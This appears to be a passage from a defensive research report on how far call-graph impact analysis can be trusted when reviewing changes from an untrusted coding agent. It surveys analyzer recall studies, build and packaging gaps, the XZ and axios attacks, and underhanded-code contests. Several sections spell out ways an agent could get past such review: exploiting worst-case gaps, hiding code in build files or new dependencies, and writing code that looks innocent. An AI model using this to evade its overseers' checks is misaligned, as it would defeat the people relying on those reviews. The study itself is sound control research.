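### What a hard-to-analyze feature says about its author

These gaps are publicly documented, so an untrusted coding agent would need no inside knowledge to learn about them. In *On the Soundness of Call Graph Construction*, Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) published a catalogue of Java's dynamic features with test programs. None of the three analyzers they tried built a sound call graph for every program, though all three supported some of the features. *Test Impact Analysis* (2018), published by the maker of a commercial analysis tool, warns that the method can't detect changes made only in configuration and lists reflection as another limit.

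Maintainers do fix some specific gaps. Rafieian and colleagues sent five reports to the maintainers of Soot, who fixed three of the problems, including missing calls that occur when Java raises an error automatically. WALA's maintainers described the same gap in their tool as an intentional tradeoff that they should document more clearly. The broad causes of missed calls have lasted much longer. *In Defense of Soundiness* listed reflection, native code and dynamic loading in 2015, and Rafieian and colleagues were still finding missed reflective calls in 2026. Better analyzers can trace a name further through a program, but they can't recover a name that hasn't yet been added to a settings file.

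Ordinary programs also use these features widely. Reif searched Java's standard library, popular open-source libraries, Android apps and other collections of code, and found that the features he tested from Java versions up to 7 were widely used in all of them. He recommends that every analyzer support reflection and the rebuilding of stored objects, whatever the code's age. *In Defense of Soundiness* adds that very few large JavaScript programs avoid eval altogether. *On the construction of soundness oracles* (2017) points out that language designers introduced such features to make programmers more productive.

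This limits what a reviewer can infer from finding reflection in a program. Suppose a fraction p of honest programs and a fraction q of deceptive programs contain reflection. Finding it multiplies the odds that a program is deceptive by q/p. If p were 0.9, an invented figure, the odds could rise by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, even if every deceptive program used reflection.

p is lower for a single change than for a whole program, so a reflective call in a change could in principle be more informative. But it would be evidence of deception only if deceptive authors added such calls more often than honest ones, and the call itself can't show that. Without further evidence, it is a reason to doubt the impact estimate but not the author's motives. A project may still have good reasons to ban these features or make authors declare them.

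## How much do static call graphs miss in ordinary code?

Researchers measure what a static call graph misses by running the program on many inputs and logging every call. They call this log a dynamic call graph. Any call that appears in the log but not in the static graph is a missed edge. In the earlier example, where function c runs whichever function a settings file names, a single run would log the missing call from c to f.

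The comparison gives only a minimum count of the edges missing from the static graph, so it can't prove that the graph is complete. Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so the log always leaves out some calls that could happen. If the static graph lacks those calls too, the comparison won't detect them.

### What a measured recall can tell

The same is not true of the measured recall, the share of logged calls that the static graph contains, because the graph may do better or worse on the calls that never ran. Helm and colleagues worked out that if r is the measured recall and c is the share of all possible calls that the runs exercised, the true recall lies between r × c and 1 − (1 − r) × c.

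Suppose a program has 100 possible calls, the runs log 50 of them, and the static graph contains 45 of those 50. The measured recall is 90%. The true recall is 45% if the graph contains none of the other 50 calls, and 95% if it contains them all. Running the program on more inputs narrows this range, but researchers can only estimate c, the share of possible calls that the runs log, because they don't have a complete list of possible calls.

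The runs should also start where the analyzer starts, usually at the program's main function. A unit test may call a function that the program never uses, and the comparison then counts that call as a missed edge even though it never happens in normal use. Helm and colleagues argue that baselines recorded from tests can be arbitrarily wrong for this reason.

Studies also differ in whether they count functions or calls. If a and c both call f, and the graph lacks only the call from c, then f is still in the graph and the function count shows no error. But an estimate of the impact of a change to f would leave out c, so the share of missed calls is more informative here. Helm and colleagues found that one analyzer's graph of Batik, a graphics toolkit, included 65% of the functions that ran but only 30% of the calls.

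### Java programs

Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020), in *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, measured the recall of static call graphs for 31 real Java programs by running the programs' own tests and automatically generated ones. The median recall was 0.884, so for half of the programs the graph missed at least 11.6% of the functions that ran. Turning on support for hard-to-analyze features raised the median to 0.935 but made the analysis much slower. The share of calls missed was probably higher than the share of functions missed.

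Helm and colleagues later built a more careful baseline for four Java programs. They collected input files from public test suites, added others by hand to reach code that had not yet run, and then used a fuzzer, which randomly alters inputs and keeps those that reach new code. Every run started at the same function as the static analysis.

The table shows their results for two algorithms, including calls inside Java's standard library. Class-hierarchy analysis uses only the inheritance relationships between classes, and adds an edge to every version of a function that a call might reach. The second algorithm, 0-CFA, is more selective because it tracks which objects each variable may hold. The ranges for class-hierarchy analysis cover OPAL and WALA. The ranges for 0-CFA also cover Doop, but the one for Batik excludes WALA, which did not finish in time.

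| Program | Class hierarchy: recall | Class hierarchy: precision | 0-CFA: recall | 0-CFA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axion, a database | 90–92% | 0.3–0.4% | 44–91% | 3–19% |
| Batik, a graphics toolkit | 86–93% | 0.8–0.9% | 30–58% | 22% |
| Jasml, a tool for compiled Java files | 87–95% | 0.2% | 37–68% | 6–12% |
| Xerces, an XML library | 83–94% | 0.6–0.7% | 34–56% | 19–22% |

Class-hierarchy analysis found most of the calls, but its graphs had between 3.4 and 5.4 million edges, and fewer than 1% of those edges ever ran. The true precision is somewhat higher, since some edges that never ran could still run. An impact estimate from such a graph would probably still mark far too much of the program as affected to be useful. The 0-CFA graphs were much smaller but missed between 9% and 70% of the logged calls.

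Results for one program also did not reliably predict results for another. Seven of the eight analyses tested had 100% recall on Jasml's own functions. On Xerces, a single reflective call caused four of the eight to omit every Xerces function from their graphs. One of those four used the same algorithm as another tool that found every Xerces function that ran.

### JavaScript and Android

*Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) tested ten versions of the same to-do-list application, most of them built on different web frameworks. The test script ran at least 97% of the application's own statements in nearly every version. The static call graphs' recall was above 80% when computed for each call site and then averaged, but lower when measured over functions or edges across the whole program. Recall also varied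 widely between the ten versions.

They also tested Juice Shop, a larger web application that security researchers use as a benchmark. They could only load it, which ran 36% of its code but still revealed 15,060 missed edges. They sensibly gave no recall figure because so much of the code had not run. Some gaps in the smaller programs were easy to close by adding descriptions of JavaScript's built-in functions, which raised recall by up to 5 percentage points.

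The worst results come from Android. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 randomly chosen recent apps for five minutes each, with random taps and other input. They compared the functions that ran with the call graphs from 13 static analysis tools. Only 126 apps could be analyzed by all 13 tools without a crash or timeout. For those apps, the graphs lacked 61% of the executed functions on average, and even the best tools missed about 40%.

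One reason is that Android itself starts many of an app's functions. On average, about one in six of the functions that ran had no caller inside the app, so a tool finds them only if it includes a description of that part of Android. Missing one function can also cause the tool to miss hundreds of others that are reachable only through it.

The random input reached only 8% of an app's code on average. Samhi and colleagues argue that this strengthens their finding, because more thorough runs would expose more gaps. That is true of the number of missed functions, but the share missed could rise or fall, as the bounds from Helm and colleagues show. Five minutes of random taps may run a lot of start-up code, which Android calls directly, and comparatively little of the app's ordinary code. However, the 126 apps were probably simpler than average, which would make the result look better than it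 should.

In the Android study, more precise algorithms missed more functions. FlowDroid, a data-leak detector, missed an average of 1,294 executed functions per app with its simplest algorithm and 1,965 with its most precise one. Sui and colleagues had found that extra precision made little difference to recall. The results probably differ because Sui and colleagues kept the same basic method and made it distinguish the circumstances of each call, whereas the Android study compared different algorithms. A selective algorithm that overlooks where the program creates an object also misses the calls to that object's functions. The Java table shows the same pattern.

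Samhi and colleagues wrote to the developers of all the tools, and five replied. The five were not surprised and said they had never aimed for a complete call graph.

### Python in 2026

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested a use of call graphs that is close to automatic approval. Their tool, SourceLens, dismisses a bug finder's warnings if they are in functions that a graph from the analyzer Joern marks as unreachable. They ran two small Python programs to see whether those functions really were unreachable.

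The first program, asciinema, records terminal sessions. Joern's graph had no path from the program's starting points to 123 of its 134 functions, but 113 of those 123 ran. The project's own test script alone ran 86 of them. In the second program, Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions that Joern's graph showed as unreachable ran. The latest version of Joern produced the same results.

An impact estimate follows the same edges backward, so for an edit to any of these functions it would leave out the main function.

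Restoring four of the missed edges in asciinema made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Reaching all 113 took 50 edges, most of which added only one function each.

The researchers tried to detect unreliable verdicts by looking for signs of an incomplete graph near each function, such as very few edges in the same file. This rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts to "unknown". It changed none of the five that concerned security warnings, although all five of those functions ran. In many of the unchanged cases, the missing edge was several calls away, outside the area the rule checked. Another check, of the average number of edges per function across the whole graph, was never triggered.

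The error rate in these two programs is weak evidence about Python in general. The researchers chose them because Joern's graph disagreed with a hand-built one, and they wrote some of the test runs after seeing the verdicts. Still, every "not reachable" verdict on a function that ran is definitely wrong.

Broader figures for Python are also low. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite two results for PyCG, another analyzer, which found about 70% of the calls in hand-built graphs of five projects but only 49% of the calls recorded in runs of 39 projects. Most of the calls it missed in those runs were to Python's built-in types, which probably matter less for judging a change to the project's own code. The hand-built graphs can also be incomplete. People spent about 10 hours on each, but the one for Sublist3r lacked 21 of the 87 direct calls that the researchers observed.

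### Comparing tools without running the program

Running a program thoroughly takes work, so Zhong, Wold and Windmann (2026), in *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth*, looked for contradictions between static graphs instead. In theory, a more precise analysis should only remove false edges. If it adds an edge, either the new edge is false or the less precise graph had missed a real one. They tested four Java tools this way on a benchmark of more than 125 programs.

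They found many contradictions, and a tool's settings could matter as much as its algorithm. When one precision setting in WALA was turned on, the old and new graphs had, on average, only 39% of their combined edges in common, mainly because the setting also activated extra handling of reflection. Similar settings in Soot changed nothing. A team that configures a tool differently from a published study therefore can't assume it will get the same recall.

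This method can show that at least one of two graphs is wrong, but not which one. It also can't find an edge that every graph misses, so agreement between two tools is weak evidence that their graphs are complete.

### CGRizz and the causes of 1,459 missed edges

Most of these studies report how much a tool misses overall, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the graph of their own program is reliable. Rafieian and colleagues built CGRizz, a system that learns the causes of missed edges and then warns about them in new programs. It works as follows:

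1. It compares static graphs with recorded calls and collects the missed edges. It leaves out calls made inside Java's standard library and calls that Java's runtime makes on its own.
2. An AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads both the program and the analyzer's source code. It proposes a cause and identifies the lines where the analyzer drops the call.
3. Other agents collect evidence. They write a small program that should reproduce the missed edge, a detector that looks for the proposed pattern while the original program runs, and a warning at the suspected lines of the analyzer. CGRizz accepts the cause only if all three agree. Otherwise it asks the agents to try again.
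4. It runs the detector on the remaining programs and groups together the missed edges that seem to have the same cause.

The researchers applied CGRizz to WALA, OPAL and Soot and collected 1,459 missed edges. The agents diagnosed 151 of these directly, at an average of 30 minutes each, and grouping accounted for another 1,227. The remaining 81 had no accepted explanation. The researchers checked the 151 diagnoses by hand and found all of them correct. Grouping was less reliable, as only 86 of 100 sampled edges had the same cause as the edge that represented their group.

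The study included only programs with at least one missed edge, so its total of 1,459 doesn't show how often the tools miss edges in general. On the 28 real applications that all three tools analyzed, each tool missed between 241 and 606 edges. The study used the tool versions that Helm and colleagues tested in 2024, so it doesn't show whether newer releases miss fewer edges.

CGRizz then puts all the warnings into a modified copy of each analyzer, which can check a new program without running it. To estimate how well this works, the researchers repeatedly set aside a fifth of the programs and measured what share of the missed edges in those programs had a cause that also occurred in the rest. The average was 74% for WALA, 82% for Soot and 92% for OPAL. For WALA the standard deviation was 30 percentage points, so the result depended heavily on which programs they set aside. They also ran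 the modified analyzers on eight new programs, where the warnings covered 75% to 83% of the causes of missed edges.

These figures measure how many gaps the warnings catch, but not how many warnings are false alarms. Rafieian and colleagues chose not to estimate the false alarm rate because a call that never ran may still be possible. That is a fair reason, but it remains unclear how useful the warnings are, since an analyzer that warned about every call would catch 100% of the gaps. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their warnings are placed too generally.

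Finally, they gave a coding agent the reports for 47 missed edges and asked it to rewrite the code without changing what the program does. A second agent wrote tests to check the result. The rewrite succeeded for 30 of them (64%). The other 17 involved library functions that the agent couldn't safely replace, or behaviour that no static analysis could resolve. This suggests that cooperative coding agents could make many programs easier to analyze. It also means that whoever writes the code can often choose whether its calls appear in the graph, without changing what the program does.

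### From the average to the worst case

Recall measured on honest code is a poor guide to how well a tool will work on changes from an untrusted coding agent, because the agent can choose what to submit. The measurements can at best estimate the average share of a change's true reach that a tool reports, across the changes people normally make. The risk from the agent depends instead on the lowest share among all the changes it could submit.

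Suppose a project has 1,000 functions. For 990 of them, the tool reports the full reach of any edit, and for the other 10 it reports none of it. Its average recall is 99%. A programmer who edits a function at random has a 1% chance of getting a misleading estimate, but an agent that can choose where to put its change could get one every time.

More generally, if the average recall is m, Markov's inequality implies that at most (1 − m)/(1 − t) of places have recall of t or lower. With m = 0.99 and t = 0, this gives 1%, as in the example. A high average limits how common bad places are, but unless it is exactly 100%, it doesn't rule them out or limit how bad they can be. A low average is more conclusive, because the worst case can't be better than the average.

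Edge recall gives every edge the same weight. A graph that lacks one edge out of 1,000 has a recall of 99.9% whether that edge leads to one function or to half the program. The results for asciinema suggest that real gaps are uneven in this way, since four edges there mattered far more than most of the others.

An agent that does many tasks may come across a place where the estimate is badly wrong, even though it doesn't usually choose where to work. A person assigns each task, and an unrelated edit in another part of the program would look odd, which makes any single change harder to exploit. But if 1% of tasks involve such a place, the chance that at least one of 200 independent tasks does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The agent would still have to recognize the opportunity, which is easier if it can run the analyzer itself. It might not need to add any unusual code, because the gap may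 already be there in code that an honest programmer wrote.

Of the studies described here, only the Android one also looked at a program whose author wanted to avoid detection. Samhi and colleagues ran their 13 tools on Scylla, a piece of Android malware, and only four could trace a path to the point where its malicious code starts. A single program can't establish a rate, and most of the tools were not built to find malware. Scylla also shows a limit of measuring recall by running programs. Its malicious code starts only under certain conditions, so a test run that doesn't meet them would not record the call, and the comparison would not count it as missed.

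## What can build scripts and packaging change outside the analyzed source?

Before a program runs, tools download outside packages, compile the source, bundle the result and install it. They can add or replace code at every step. An impact estimate based only on a call graph of the project's source leaves these changes out.

### From source to running program

The details vary between languages, but most software goes through steps like these:

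| Step | What happens | What a graph of the project's source leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency resolution | A package manager reads a list of outside packages that the project needs, picks a version of each and downloads it | The code in those packages, including new versions that arrive without any edit to the project |
| Build | Build scripts generate code, choose which files to compile and set the compiler's options | What the scripts do, and any code that exists only after they run |
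| Packaging | A person or an automated service bundles files into an archive for release | Files that are in the archive but not in the repository |
| Installation | The package manager unpacks the archive and may run scripts that came with it | What those scripts do to the machine |
| Start-up | The operating system loads shared libraries and connects the program to them | Which libraries it loads, and any code that runs while they load |

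Many Java analyzers read compiled files, so they can include code that the build generated. Other analyzers also cover the downloaded packages. But Assay and code-review-graph build their graphs from the files in a repository, which may be all that is available when someone proposes a change.

The backward walk finds no callers when it starts from an edited build script, because no function in the program calls the script. Yet the edit may alter every file that the script compiles. Even a compiler option can change what a program does, and one entry in a contest for deceptive code relied on this.

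### Files that builds use but don't list

Build tools have dependency graphs of their own. In Make, a tool common in C projects, developers list the files that each part of the build needs. When a file changes, Make rebuilds only the parts that list it. An impact tool could use the same lists, but developers write many of them by hand and often leave files out.

In *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds*, Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues (2020) measured how often build tasks have undeclared dependencies, which are files that a task uses but does not declare. They ran one full build of each project and logged every file the build opened, marking the start and end of each task to show which task had opened which file.

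The researchers found at least one undeclared dependency in 249 of the 300 Make projects they tested (83%), affecting 15,740 build rules. The problem was less common in Gradle, a build tool used mostly for Java and Android, where 58 of 312 projects (19%) had one. The researchers confirmed the faults by changing the undeclared files and checking that the build tool failed to redo the tasks that needed them. Developers of 45 projects later fixed more than 230 of the faults the study found, some of which concerned the order of build tasks.

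In *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) followed 12 C and C++ projects through 20 consecutive changes each. Their tool, EChecker, monitors which files a build opens and infers new dependencies from edits to the source and build files. It reported 1,635 undeclared dependencies, of which 16 were false alarms. More than half of the reported dependencies were in the Python interpreter, and three projects had none.

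One of the projects was fzy, a small program for searching lists in a terminal. A compiled file in fzy depends on six source files, but the build script declares only four of them. If a developer edits one of the other two, Make keeps the old compiled file until something else triggers a rebuild, and tests run in the meantime use the old code. An impact estimate based on the declared list would also omit that compiled file.

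EChecker's measured recall was 100%, but only for each project's default settings. The researchers drew up the list of correct answers by tracing builds with those same settings, so a dependency that appears only under other settings would be missing from both the list and EChecker's results. They acknowledge that EChecker can't find errors in configurations it doesn't build.

Most of the undeclared files in the Make projects were headers, which hold shared declarations and which C source files include by name. A source analyzer can follow those names, so the 83% figure doesn't measure how often call graphs are wrong. A header generated during the build is harder to follow because it may not exist when the analyzer runs. EChecker finds such files by monitoring the build. Still, if honest developers so often fail to list what their builds use, a build description alone is a poor basis for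 a security check.

### Packages that differ from their repositories

Reviewers usually read the code in a repository, but users often install a separately published package. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) uses the term "phantom files" for files in the package but not the repository. Many get there innocently, for example when developers publish a translated or compiled version of their code, bundle other packages with it, or include log files by mistake.

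The study found 461 packages with phantom files in only some of their updates, about half of all packages with any such files. The researchers presume that many of these cases were accidental, but they suggest that users inspect phantom files when an update first introduces them. That advice is sensible, but a phantom file is weak evidence of an attack because hundreds of packages have them for ordinary reasons.

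Java packages show the same pattern. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) compared the source files shipped with 28 packages to the matching versions of their repositories. For 23 packages, at least one shipped source file was missing from the repository.

Even when a package is verifiably linked to its source, it can contain files that an analysis of that source misses. *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (2026) examined Vite, a JavaScript build tool. A signed record tied Vite 7.3.7 to the exact version of the repository that the researchers had analyzed. But the package also contained generated files that were not in the repository, so the researchers' graph of the source did not include them. The researchers also did not reproduce the build, which would have helped check whether the generated files came from that source.

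### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression programs included in many Linux systems. Other software can use its compression code by loading its library, liblzma. On 29 March 2024, Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that someone had planted a backdoor in XZ Utils. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), anyone with the right private key could run commands on an affected server without logging in. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

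The attacker, using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began contributing to XZ in 2021. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid, and other accounts complained to him about slow progress. In an email quoted in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Collin wrote that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By December 2022, Jia Tan was merging changes alone. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) notes that it is still hard to tell such behaviour from an enthusiastic volunteer's.

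In February 2024, Jia Tan added several compressed files to XZ's test data. Two of them contained the hidden backdoor but were harmless by themselves. The code that activated them was in a build file that Jia Tan included only in the release archives (tarballs), not in the repository. When a Linux distribution compiled XZ from one of these tarballs, the build file extracted the hidden code and added it to liblzma. NVD's vulnerability entry, *CVE-2024-3094 Detail*, says that any software linked to the altered library could use it.

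Collin, whose username is Larhzu, later published his own account, *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024). He confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the malicious tarballs for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and that the activating code was never in the Git repository, so reading every source file there would not have revealed it.

The hand-made tarballs did not stand out, because C developers often upload archives with extra build files that make the software easier to compile on different systems. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 came directly from archives that a hosting site generates from the repository. The researchers could not trace the origin of 9, and the rest came from separately prepared archives or other distribution channels.

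#### How a compression library reached remote login

OpenSSH, which handles remote login on many Linux servers, does not directly use the compression library liblzma. But Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH so that it can notify systemd, the software that manages a machine's services. The modified version loaded a library called libsystemd, which depended on liblzma, so the login server loaded liblzma too. The backdoor ran while the server was starting and redirected a function involved in checking login keys.

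A graph of OpenSSH's source would not show this connection, because the distributions added it afterwards. A graph of XZ's source would not show it either, since it includes only calls within XZ. A developer could have found the connection by graphing the source of OpenSSH, systemd and XZ together with the distributions' modifications. That larger graph would show that an honest mistake in liblzma might affect remote login.

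It would probably not have revealed the attack, though. The suspicious files in the repository were test data, and Freund found that not even the tests in version 5.6.0 used them. A backward walk from those files would have found no dependents, because their connection to liblzma came from the altered build file, which was only in the tarball. An impact estimate for the change that added the files would have been close to zero, even though the change reached the login servers of some Linux distributions once the tarball was released.

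Tracing the build could have helped, since the log would have shown the library's build opening test data. But the malicious script acted only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package on a common type of Linux system. Freund thought this was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A trace of any other build would have looked normal, a limitation that Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge for EChecker.

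Jia Tan also benefited from automated approval based on who wrote a change. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, tests open-source projects by feeding them unusual inputs. In 2023, Jia Tan requested that XZ be tested there with one feature turned off. The feature was incompatible with the testing, and the backdoor later needed it. A bot labelled the request ready to merge because it came from an XZ maintainer, and it was merged quickly. Vercel's rule against automatically approving first-time contributors would not have applied to Jia Tan.

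#### How Freund noticed

Freund found the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks he had noticed that remote logins on some Debian machines used a lot of processor time, and that valgrind, a tool that checks how a running program uses memory, reported errors. He measured a failed login at 0.807 seconds with the altered library, up from 0.299 seconds before. He first suspected Debian's own package, but then traced the problem to XZ.

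All of these clues came from running the software. The attacker had also noticed the valgrind errors and tried to remove them in version 5.6.1. If the backdoor had been faster and had caused no memory errors, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Freund reported the backdoor 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. By then, few distributions had adopted the malicious versions, and most of those had put them only in pre-release systems. CISA's *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, advised users to return to an earlier version and look for signs of malicious activity. Lins and colleagues, writing soon afterwards, knew of no evidence that the attacker had used the backdoor. Collin released clean versions on 29 May.

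### The axios attack of March 2026

Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, is downloaded over 100 million times a week (Wright, 2026, *Axios NPM Supply Chain Compromise*). On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to the maintainer's account, quoted by Solar Designer (2026) on a security mailing list, the attacker gained access to the lead maintainer's computer through an elaborate deception involving a fake Slack workspace and an online meeting.

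The source code in one of the malicious versions of axios, 1.14.1, was identical to the previous version's. Datadog Security Labs (2026) found that the only meaningful change was a new dependency, a package called plain-crypto-js. Trend Micro searched all 86 files of the axios source and found that none of them used it. The package was listed only so that npm would download it and run its install script. According to Willison (2026), the malware stole credentials and gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

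In Tiwari and colleagues' notation, Δ for this change would contain only the part of the project with the edited dependency list. If no other code imports that part, no chain of dependencies leads back to it, so BR(Δ) = Δ. An impact tool would then report the smallest possible estimate, even though the change's true reach included the computers of people who installed the package. A tool could avoid this particular mistake by treating any new dependency as high-risk, whether or not the code imports it.

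Such a rule would not have protected projects that merely used axios. Many projects accept any compatible new version of a package, so a fresh installation could have fetched the malicious one without anyone editing the project, leaving no change for a tool to assess. The axios project's reviewers may have had no chance to object either, since Willison points out that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub.

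The axios attack is weaker evidence than the XZ backdoor about what an untrusted coding agent might do, because the axios attacker stole a maintainer's access. Jia Tan, who planted the XZ backdoor, was an accepted contributor, which is closer to the agent's position. But an agent could propose a new dependency without stolen access, because adding dependencies is a routine part of programming.

### What package managers changed

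GitHub, which owns npm, announced stricter defaults in June 2026 and released them in July. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm no longer runs install scripts from dependencies unless the project has approved them. This includes the automatic compilation of native code, which npm used to start even for packages without an install script. By default, npm also does not install dependencies directly from a Git repository or a web address.

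In *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Poireault (2026) presented the update as a defence against attacks that spread through installed software. GitHub did not name axios or any other incident as the reason in its announcements. It had announced one of the changes, the restriction on Git dependencies, in February, before the axios attack.

GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) says that access tokens that skip two-factor authentication will no longer allow direct package publishing, probably from around January 2027. Publishers will still be able to submit packages with these tokens, but a person will have to approve each package before it becomes public. The alternative is trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts packages from an automated workflow that the project has registered in advance.

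The new default for install scripts would probably have stopped the axios malware on any machine that used that default. No axios code imported plain-crypto-js, so only that package's install script would have started the malware. But attackers can also put malicious code in the part of a package that runs in normal use. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes one such package, which had millions of recorded downloads. An analyzer can at least examine such code if it reads a project's dependencies as well as the project's own source.

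Other tools now delay new releases. pnpm, an alternative to npm, stopped running dependencies' install scripts in January 2025. Robert reports that since April 2026 pnpm has also waited 24 hours by default before accepting a new version. *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) describes a similar waiting period in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, and a freeze on older releases at PyPI, the main Python registry.

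Delaying the installation of new releases helps only if someone discovers the attack before the delay ends. The warning about axios reached the security mailing list about seven hours after the first malicious version came out, so a 24-hour wait would have protected users. The same wait would not have helped with XZ, because discovery took more than a month.

A missing record of where a package came from is a good reason to hold back an update, but a valid record doesn't prove that the package is safe. The last genuine axios version had a record showing that the project's automated workflow had published it, and Trend Micro found that the malicious version had no such record. But in September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* on a compromised npm package whose record was valid.

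Most of these measures protect a project from other people's packages but do much less against a coding agent working on the project itself. According to Robert, npm still runs the project's own install scripts, which an agent may be able to edit. The project's list of approved dependency scripts is in the same file as its list of dependencies, so an agent with permission to change that file could add a package and approve its script in one edit, unless the project requires a person to review every change to the file.

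## What did underhanded-code contests show?

Underhanded code is source code that looks correct to a reviewer but does something harmful. Its writer leaves all of it in view and relies on readers to misunderstand it, whereas the XZ attacker kept part of the backdoor out of the repository. Someone tried to slip underhanded code into the Linux kernel in 2003, but most public examples come from contests. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) traces the first contest to 2004.

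### Three contests and what their judges rewarded

Daniel Horn ran the Obfuscated V Contest around the 2004 US presidential election. Entrants had to write a program that appeared to count votes properly but favoured one candidate (Horn 2004, *The Obfuscated V contest*). In one category, the program had to count correctly until election day, 2 November, and cheat only then. Horn planned to run those entries on 1 November to check that their totals were right. The next day, judges would read the code, pick the program in each category that looked most correct, and run it. If it miscounted, it would win; otherwise, the judges would try the next program.

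One of the entrants was Scott Craver of Binghamton University, who later founded the Underhanded C Contest. It ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015, with challenges such as skimming money from financial transactions or leaking information to an eavesdropper. Craver's *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016) describes the scoring rules. Short, readable programs earned more points because it is harder to hide a flaw in them. Judges also gave more points for flaws that would pass as an honest mistake if found, and for flaws that stayed inconspicuous in an editor with syntax highlighting. Entrants explained their trick in a separate file, so the judges could first read the program without knowing what to look for.

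Solidity is a language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Nick Johnson organized the first Underhanded Solidity Contest in 2017, and the team that develops the language revived it in 2020 and 2022. According to *The Underhanded Solidity Contest is back!* (Heintel, 2020), judges read anonymous entries and scored them on simplicity, plausibility and originality. Heintel warned entrants that switching to low-level instructions without a clear reason would look suspicious, however clever the flaw was. The 2022 contest also asked for explanations in a separate file (Solidity, 2022).

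In all three contests, the judges rewarded code that looked innocent to a person. No contest had a rule about whether a tool would underestimate how much of a program the code affects. The contests are therefore mainly evidence about whether a reader can tell what code does. This matters for impact estimates because a reader who has a correct estimate may still misjudge what the code does.

### The 2015 winner and its correct call graph

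Craver set the 2015 challenge with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction. In it, two invented countries agree to destroy nuclear warheads, and each wants to verify that the other isn't destroying fakes. A scan can show whether a warhead contains fissile material such as plutonium, but it would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The countries therefore let a computer compare each scan with a reference scan and display only "yes" or "no". Entrants wrote the function that makes this comparison. The function had to work properly in general but accept a fake under conditions the host country could arrange.

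More than 40 people or teams entered. About a third of the entries relied on the same quirk in how computers compare undefined numbers. The judges left most of these off their shortlist because the entries assumed the host could alter the input, omitted a check programmers would expect, or needed contrived conditions. Other entries misbehaved only if someone tampered with the computer, such as by changing its clock. Inspection experts told the organizers that such tampering couldn't be ruled out. Still, the judges tended to prefer programs that responded only to the scanned object, because these needed no further assumptions.

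The winner was Linus Åkesson, whose program has 66 lines, according to his page *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016). One file stores each measurement in eight bytes, but the file that compares the scans reads each measurement as four bytes. If a scan has 1,000 measurements, which take up 8,000 bytes, the comparison reads only the first 4,000 bytes, or half the scan. It also misreads the values in that half, which makes strong and weak signals look much more alike than they are. As a result, the program can accept an object from which someone has removed most of the fissile material.

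Craver points out that nothing else in the program is unusual. The program compares the scans by a standard method, so a reader who overlooks the disagreement between the two files has no other reason to be suspicious. A C compiler normally wouldn't detect the disagreement either, because it processes each file separately and neither file contradicts itself.

A call graph of this program would be correct, because the source names the target of every call. The function that answers "yes" or "no" calls the comparison function, which calls other functions to scale the scans and multiply them together. If a developer replaced an honest comparison function with Åkesson's, a backward walk would correctly report everything that depends on it. But the walk would return the same list if the two files used the same size for a number, because a call graph does not record how each function interprets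 the data it receives. The impact estimate could have 100% recall and still not show that the program now accepts fake warheads.

Call graphs also usually leave out the order of calls. Tynan Richards won the 2022 Underhanded Solidity Contest with a digital token exchange whose flaw depends on that order. The exchange's operator supposedly has to announce a higher fee seven days in advance, so that users have time to withdraw their money. Heintel (2022), in *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022*, explains that the delay fails because Solidity evaluates the parts of one kind of statement in an unexpected order. The new fee takes effect at once, and the operator can set it high enough to take everything in the exchange. A call graph would correctly include both calls, but it would look the same if they ran in the safe order.

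In both programs the flaw is in code that handles the main task, so a good impact estimate could still help get the change reviewed. The reviewer would then have to find the flaw by reading code that the entrants had written to hide it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* notes that there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms-control inspections.

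### Wheeler's test of five simple checks

David Wheeler wanted to know whether simple countermeasures could catch such programs, and he had found no evidence that anyone had measured this. He did the study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. His first data set was the published entries to the Obfuscated V Contest, including two of his own.

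He first had to find the lines responsible for each miscount. The organizers had published a short explanation of every entry, but four of these turned out to be wrong, misleading or incomplete:

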